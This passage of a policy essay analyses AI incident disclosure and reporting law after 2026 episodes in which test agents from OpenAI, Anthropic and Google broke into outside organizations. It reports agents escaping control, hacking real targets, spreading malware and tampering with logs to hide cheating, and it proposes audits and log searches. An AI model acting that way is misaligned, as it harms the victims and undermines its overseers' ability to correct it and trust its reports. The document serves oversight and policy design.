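Outside investigators also traced an incident to OpenAI. Between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left results and hints for other agents on a German wiki for software developers. Four cybersecurity experts counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The experts could count the edits because the agents had made them on a third party's website.

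Some breaches are hard to hide. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and anyone reading the German wiki could have noticed thousands of strange edits. But at least two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing up to three months later, and those breaches might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not gone through its records.

| | OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the breaches happened | July 11–13 | From April | May |
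| Who found them | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own test | Anthropic's staff | Irregular, the testing contractor |
| What prompted the search | A security alert on July 19 | OpenAI's announcement | The news about Hugging Face |
| Victims told | July 20 | July 27, though one could not be reached at first | After Irregular's notice in late July |
| Public told | July 21 | July 30 | After a press report, more than a month later |
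| What followed | Demands for records and a pause, an EU inquiry, a Florida court filing, a California lawsuit | Demands for a pause, an EU inquiry | Press comparison with the two companies that had disclosed |

### Whether disclosure made things worse for them

OpenAI's first announcement immediately brought demands for more details. By July 24, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had posted 13 points he wanted explored, and the security company Penligent had listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not disclosed, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Members of Congress asked for records, with little success. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the disclosures by demanding that OpenAI and Anthropic pause development.

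California then subpoenaed OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop the company from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). By mid-October the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents.

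Google is the natural comparison for Anthropic because both had used Irregular, and in both cases a model broke into three outside organizations during a hacking test. Anthropic published within a week of finding out and drew a senator's demand and a European inquiry. Google kept quiet and faced no public questions for at least a month, then got a bad headline. This fits Arnold and Llerena's warning that companies that volunteer information come under more scrutiny.

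However, the incidents differed in ways that would matter to officials. One of Anthropic's models spread malicious software, and another carried on after recognizing that its target was real, whereas Google says its model stopped each time. Google's breaches also came to light later, so officials had less time to react. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from disclosure.

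Anthropic also benefited from disclosing. In its post, it described its incidents in its own words, listed how they differed from OpenAI's, and pointed out that its newest model had stopped on its own. Google, by contrast, first had to answer questions from a newspaper. Publishing second was probably also easier for Anthropic, since OpenAI had already faced the strongest reaction.

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing than either of the others. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved, and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its investigation. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might well have identified it within days. The Justice Department's policy would probably not treat such a disclosure as voluntary. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weak evidence, and Anthropic's better evidence, that developers will disclose things nobody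 else would have discovered.

### What the outside reviewers agreed not to examine

On August 26, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the period it covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as July 7 to July 13, while the San Francisco news site Mission Local gives it as June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude the first warning signs in May.

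According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, said this left unanswered what OpenAI knew and when.

These are the questions a plaintiff would ask to prove recklessness. OpenAI's technical report also says that outside lawyers worked on the response, assisted by experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. Schwarcz and colleagues found that companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings out of court. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as getting a report out quickly, and it published a lot of unflattering technical detail. But if fear of a lawsuit influenced OpenAI, it probably affected what the company let outsiders examine more than whether it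 investigated.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and wants civil penalties and changes in how the company operates. According to NPR, the state also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance. In the complaint, California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up.

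The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly. In July, OpenAI had said its review was finding "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. The two statements may describe different things, since an agent can escape its developer's control without entering anyone's account. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

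The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so a cautious lawyer could cite it as a reason to disclose less. But the state also objects to what OpenAI left out, including details of dozens of other incidents, and it got the figure of 80 anyway, so a lawyer could just as reasonably conclude that disclosing only part is riskier than disclosing everything.

The suit also differs from the earlier examples because the state says the test itself endangered the public, whereas an ordinary red-team finding harms nobody. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of having "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures". If courts agree, a developer could reduce its legal risk by containing its tests better or by running fewer of them. Leaving the logs unread would not undo the harm, although it might make the harm harder for the state to prove.

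### Whether anyone had to report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta and German wiki incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with SB 53.

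Nobody had died or been injured, so the breach could be reportable only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means to solve their task, because there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report, published 16 days after the hearing, provides some of that evidence. It describes models that sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to hide their cheating.

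That strengthens the case that there was deception, but the law also requires an incident to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. The breach may therefore still not qualify. The officials, though, had announced their conclusion before some of the relevant facts were public, and had relied on the developer's voluntary account to judge whether it was legally required to report to them.

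SB 53 might still apply, because it fines developers that break their own frameworks. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its published framework required, according to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026). The accusation is not a finding by the state.

On July 23, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the EU's law but that future ones may not be. OpenAI later filed a report about the German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, but stressed that such reports must be accurate.

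Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* then reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another recently discovered incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company. The law requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but doesn't make clear how serious an incident has to be, so OpenAI may have believed it didn't have to report this one.

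### Searching without a penalty for incomplete disclosure

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act on August 2. By then OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic had searched its records and published the results, and Google had heard from Irregular. California officials didn't think the Hugging Face breach had to be reported, so OpenAI faced no fine there for not reporting it. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applied, with its good-faith exception.

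These searches therefore took place with almost no penalty for incomplete disclosure, so Anthropic's decision to search doesn't show that developers would still search under a strict one. Nor does Google's silence show that a penalty discourages companies from investigating, because Google faced little penalty for silence and already knew what had happened. Supporters of strict penalties might argue that one would have made Google disclose sooner. It plausibly could have, but that is an effect on disclosure, not on the decision to search.

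The events provide more evidence about the other deterrents. Anthropic began its search while OpenAI was facing intense questioning, so it knew that findings could bring bad publicity and might end up in court. It still searched widely enough to find six runs among 141,006. Anthropic is only one company, and it markets itself partly on safety, but its search makes it harder to argue that these fears always keep developers from looking.

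Testing did fall after July, but Anthropic and OpenAI said they were cutting back to fix safety and security problems. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI shut down the test that had led to the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who later counts tests to measure a chilling effect will have to separate these cuts from any made on legal advice.

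Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining more of their records. OpenAI says it has reviewed millions of past runs, and Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal uses of its most advanced models as agents. OpenAI also asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

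Developers' decisions after November will be a better test of the effect of legal risk, and of the lawyer's advice, than anything that happened in July. A developer deciding whether to open an old log now knows that the EU can enforce its reporting rules and that California has used one company's disclosures against it in court.

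## How disclosure rules can keep investigation worthwhile

Lawmakers can make it safer for a developer to find a problem in an old log, or riskier to leave the log unread. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that a legal duty to disclose safety test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously, and suggested several remedies. After the break-ins of summer 2026, Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, a research center for AI governance. No single measure in these proposals addresses all four deterrents (the candor penalty, liability for the harm, the use of findings as evidence, and bad publicity), and a determined company could abuse any of the measures.

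### A duty to look

A regulator that makes developers look for risks has to specify the tests, monitoring and records it requires. The law can also treat a developer as knowing whatever the required search would have shown. If a developer was due to search its logs in April, the deadline for reporting an incident recorded in them then runs from April, even if nobody opens them until the next year.

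GovAI's brief recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, and extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source. An industry coalition's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would also require participating companies to keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

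A reader's comment on *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about SAFE, gives an example of why such records matter. An agent called ROME escaped during training at Alibaba, and the company's cloud firewall caught it. The training team first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. The team traced the alerts to its own agent only by matching their times with records of the training run. Without those records, it might have kept looking for an outside attacker.

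A duty to look leaves all four deterrents in place, but a developer can no longer easily avoid them by staying ignorant. It could still run only the required tests, or design them so that the model passes. If a rule only required developers to read a sample of their logs, they would also miss rare events. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of Anthropic's six bad runs, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total.

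An automated search of every log, with staff reading whatever it flags, would probably catch more for less money. But a developer could set the search to flag almost nothing. A regulator could check for this by planting a few fake escapes in the logs and seeing whether the search finds them.

### Honest and dishonest omissions

Suppose a developer reports that an agent broke into one company, and three weeks later its staff learn that the agent had broken into two. Under a graded rule, the penalty depends on why the developer left out the second company. If staff searched properly and missed the second break-in, the developer corrects the report and pays nothing. If somebody ignored an obvious lead, the developer pays a modest fine. If the developer left the company out on purpose, it pays a large fine.

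Kolt and colleagues suggest legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which they think would strongly encourage developers to set up good reporting processes. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose shielding companies that report promptly and transparently, unless there was willful negligence or misconduct. This shield would apparently cover ordinary carelessness, which Kolt and colleagues would punish.

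Lawmakers have some reason to forgive careless mistakes, because a developer that reads more logs and files more reports has more chances to make them. If lawmakers do fine carelessness, the fine should be well below the one for not investigating, so that investigating doesn't become the riskier choice.

Grading directly affects the candor penalty. In the invented example with a $100 million fine, a state that wrongly punished just over 3% of honest reports deterred the developer from searching. A correction period lowers that error rate because the developer can fix most honest omissions before anyone considers a fine.

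A developer could exploit the correction period by filing a thin report on time and withholding the rest unless an official asks. The law can prevent this by allowing a correction only if the developer makes it before the regulator raises the omission and within a few days of any employee learning the missing fact.

Proving what a company knew is harder, because the regulator would want emails and meeting notes that may not exist. Some GM employees, for example, avoided taking notes because they thought the lawyers disliked the practice. The regulator would do better to judge carelessness by evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's notes, such as whether staff opened the files that the search flagged.

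### Credit for finding and fixing a problem

The shield that Gailmard and colleagues propose is a form of self-disclosure credit, which usually depends on conditions like EPA's. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports. A pilot seems sensible because nobody knows how AI developers would respond, and a regulator can end a pilot more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

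The regulator would learn much more from a pilot if it recorded how many logs each developer had searched before and during the trial. Even with good records, five or so developers are too few for a convincing statistical test.

Kolt and colleagues also describe a bond for developers that volunteer to report. Each developer pays a sum in advance and gets it back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. A company that deposited $50 million might recover $5 million every quarter for two and a half years. Because the organizers would already hold the money, they could penalize a company that stopped cooperating without going to court. But someone has to judge whether a developer is acting in good faith, and a very rich developer might give up its deposit to keep an embarrassing incident quiet.

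Credit reduces only the state's own penalty for the event, so it is worth no more than that penalty, which California caps at $1 million per violation. To make credit attractive, a state would first have to raise the fines for failures such as poorly contained tests and apply them whether or not the developer knew about the failure.

A company can abuse credit for disclosure by reporting a violation without fixing it, as Southwest Airlines did. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix failures, and would have officials check that they made the changes. A developer that knowingly released a dangerous model should get no credit for admitting it later.

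Serious harm is a harder case. Giving a smaller discount for it, instead of none as EPA does, would preserve some reason to search.

Credit may also be politically difficult. Justin Philip Flores, the reader who described the Alibaba case, thinks it would be hard to persuade lawmakers to offer AI companies immunity after that summer's escapes. Stricter conditions would make his objection easier to answer but give developers less reason to accept the offer.

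### Protecting the report and leaving the facts open

The law can stop opponents from using a company's report against it and still hold the company responsible for what happened. Suppose a developer reports that its agent copied patient records from a clinic. Under such a law, the clinic's lawyers couldn't show the report to a jury, but they could obtain the logs, question the engineers and win damages. The state could also punish a violation it proved from the logs.

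Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, modeled on those in environmental and financial regulation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want targeted protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. They add that the protection should not create a liability gap, which would leave victims with nobody to sue.

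Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 American reporting systems and listed a shield from civil liability in four of them. In the two that cover drugs and medical devices, the shield protects healthcare providers who report voluntarily. Manufacturers have to report, and the survey lists no shield for them. These two systems are a poor precedent for broad protection of AI developers, who resemble the manufacturers. Protecting only the report would be a more modest measure.

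This measure addresses developers' fear that their findings will be used against them in court. It might not lead them to investigate much more, since environmental audits were about as common in states without privilege laws as in states with them. But it could still lead them to write down what they find, and engineers need those records to fix a model.

A developer might abuse the protection by attaching every damaging email to its report and claiming they are all secret. The protection should therefore cover only the report and its drafts, not documents that would have existed anyway. Victims also need help finding the facts, because a small clinic can't search a hundred thousand transcripts. The developer should have to tell each victim what its system did, when, and which data it took. A California law might not bind a court in another state, so federal protection would be worth more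 to the developer.

### A recipient that doesn't enforce the law

Pilots send their reports to NASA because NASA can't take away their licenses. To inform reporting systems for AI, Wei and Heim examine nine systems from safety-critical industries and compare agencies that regulate with agencies that don't. They classify the systems along seven dimensions, including who sends and receives reports, whether anyone enforces the duty to report, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. They aim to show when each choice is more or less appropriate, and don't recommend one model for every purpose.

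SAFE is the most concrete attempt so far to create a recipient for disclosures that has no enforcement powers. Participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the proposal for comment on August 4, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Axios reports that the draft seeks participation from AI developers, companies that deploy their models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure.

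The AI company TinyFish compared the draft with NASA's system and found that SAFE has no independent recipient, since reports go to the alliance itself. SAFE also has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose, and it lists removing identifying details as a principle but has not yet put it into practice. A developer that submitted a report would therefore be trusting an alliance of other technology companies, with no promise from any government.

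Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, makes the related criticism in the CircleID article that the draft admits governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no international public institution a role. He once reported to NASA that he had strayed into controlled airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He thought he had been cleared to enter, but the controller had told him to stay out. Every pilot can learn from the report without knowing his name.

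Accascina would keep reports confidential and publish the lessons, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but it shouldn't be the only judge of whether publication is safe. An AI bulletin could warn, for example, that models sometimes mistake real websites for part of a simulation.

The largest developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. But it is unclear how they use the agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The forum's own brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*,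 stresses getting usable information quickly to the people who need it, and includes loss of control among the risks. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute some themselves, so that no company could benefit from others' disclosures while staying silent.

Sending disclosures to a separate recipient reduces developers' fear of official action. Kolt and colleagues would remove names from what other developers and outside experts see, which reduces the fear of publicity, but would let trusted government bodies see the names. They accept that readers may sometimes guess the company from the tests it describes.

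Companies could also bury bad news by disclosing it to a friendly recipient. Flores asked what SAFE could offer when it depends on voluntary disclosure, and Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common record where none exists. That isn't enough for serious incidents, which developers should report directly to the regulator.

People disagree about how much else the regulator should receive. GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses, while Gailmard and colleagues would begin by requiring reports only of a narrow class of severe events and leave lesser ones to voluntary channels, so that trivial reports don't overwhelm the agency. That is a serious concern if thousands of businesses have to report, but less so with five large developers. If each filed 80 reports a year, the number of times OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the regulator would receive 400.

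### Reports on a schedule

Under the state laws, each assessment of internal-use risk adds to what a developer must disclose. A periodic report weakens that link if the developer has to answer the same questions every quarter, however many assessments it has made. For example, if one question is which worrying behaviors the developer monitors, a developer that monitors none has to write "none".

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer significantly changes how it uses its models internally. They would give priority to four subjects:

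- the behaviors the developer monitors and how it plans to respond to them
- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones
- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews

The length of a report could depend on how much has changed since the last one. Charnock and colleagues cite a proposal under which a developer with a much more capable model would write a full report, while a developer whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its previous report. This would save developers work and make the important reports easier to notice.

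A schedule mainly reduces the publicity and official attention that each additional assessment attracts, but the contents can still be damaging. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. They suggest publishing only high-level summaries and sharing the details in confidence with regulators and trusted outsiders.

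Companies can abuse both kinds of timing. With a fixed schedule, a company can copy its last report or postpone an awkward test until the day after the deadline. With reports triggered by significant changes, the company decides which changes are significant, and it may be tempted to rush when changes are frequent. Gailmard and colleagues prefer reports triggered by actual events because these leave companies less discretion than periodic self-assessments do. Developers could combine the two approaches by reporting their assessments and monitoring every quarter and incidents as they happen.

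Outsiders cannot easily check any of these reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic when the only evidence against a false report is on the developer's own servers.

### Outside auditors and investigators

Audits give developers less control over whether their risks are investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and examine both the products it sells and how it uses models internally. The auditors would combine thorough periodic reviews with automated monitoring, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents.

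They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential material and assess the whole company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. An auditor today could therefore confirm that a log search took place but might not notice that some logs were missing.

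GovAI wants independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and notes that the EU's rules don't require them. Unlike the researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack, an investigator appointed by law could set the scope without asking the developer.

Outsiders can find problems a developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of the research organization METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic cooperated, so this doesn't show what an auditor could find at a company that didn't want to be audited.

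Audits mainly make it likely that someone will find a risk even if the company doesn't look for it. The company still has reasons to fear a finding, although an auditor who keeps the details confidential can reduce bad publicity. A company might respond to audits by hiring a lenient auditor or by limiting what the auditor sees.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and those companies. Standard contracts would keep companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors. Companies could correct factual errors before publication, which would give developers worried about an unfair report some protection, but they could not influence the conclusions.

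### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, uses several of these measures. Six House members from both parties introduced it two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold in the state laws. Substantial later modifications count toward the computing total, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In early September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and had also been referred to the science committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

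As introduced, the bill would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would arguably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which California's law did not cover. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the very largest, probably about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed outside organization for ongoing assessment. The bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those of California, New York and Illinois.

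Under the lower threshold, a log search would turn up more reportable incidents, which gives developers another reason not to search. The audits could offset this if auditors check that the searches happen. But the bill gives officials no new power to demand documents after an incident, so they would depend largely on the developer and its auditors for the facts.

### One rule and three developers

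This sample rule, with invented amounts, combines all seven measures. Every quarter, a developer must answer a fixed set of questions and run an automated search of all its logs for signs that a model evaded monitoring or reached outside systems. Staff must read whatever the search flags, and an outside auditor must check the answers and the search. The developer must keep the logs for two years.

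When staff learn of an incident, the developer has 72 hours to report it to the victims and to a technical agency that can't impose fines. The agency publishes lessons without names and refers a case to the attorney general only if it suspects concealment, a skipped search or a failure to make repairs. The developer has 10 days after discovering an honest omission to correct it without penalty. Nobody can use the report against the developer in court, but the logs remain available to the state and to victims.

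The state fines a developer $5 million for letting an agent escape from a test, but waives the fine if the developer found the escape through its search, reported it on time and fixed the cause within 60 days. The fine is $1 million for a careless omission, $20 million for skipping the search and $30 million for deliberate concealment.

Suppose that at each of three developers, an agent escapes from a test and breaks into two small companies, causing $1 million in total losses. The first developer runs the search, finds both break-ins, reports them and repairs its test environment. The second also runs the search, but finds and reports only one break-in. The third never runs the search, and its auditor notices. The regulator then orders one, which uncovers both break-ins.

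| Developer | Fine under the sample rule | Owed to victims if they win in court | Fine under California's current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and reports both break-ins | None | $1 million | None |
| Reports in good faith but misses one | None if it corrects the report in time; $1 million if staff ignored a flagged file | $1 million | None |
| Never runs the required search | $25 million ($20 million for the search, $5 million for the escape) | $1 million | None, unless its published framework promised the search; then up to $1 million |

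The second developer keeps its credit for the escape because it searched, reported what it found and repaired the cause. The most it could owe under the rule is a $1 million fine, far less than the $20 million fine for not searching. The third would owe that $20 million even if its logs had turned out to be clean, so it can't rely on clean logs to avoid the fine. In the earlier invented example, the developer carried out the review because skipping it had an expected cost of just over $0.4 million. Even if auditors noticed only one skipped search in 40, a $20 million fine would give skipping a higher expected cost, $0.5 million.

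Stopping a developer from hiding what it finds is harder. A developer that ran the search and concealed both break-ins would face $35 million in penalties if the state caught it. If an honest report would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost business, concealment is cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is below one in seven. It would also save $10 million by claiming that it never ran the search. To prevent that, the search software should send the auditor a record every time it runs, before anyone at the company has read the results.
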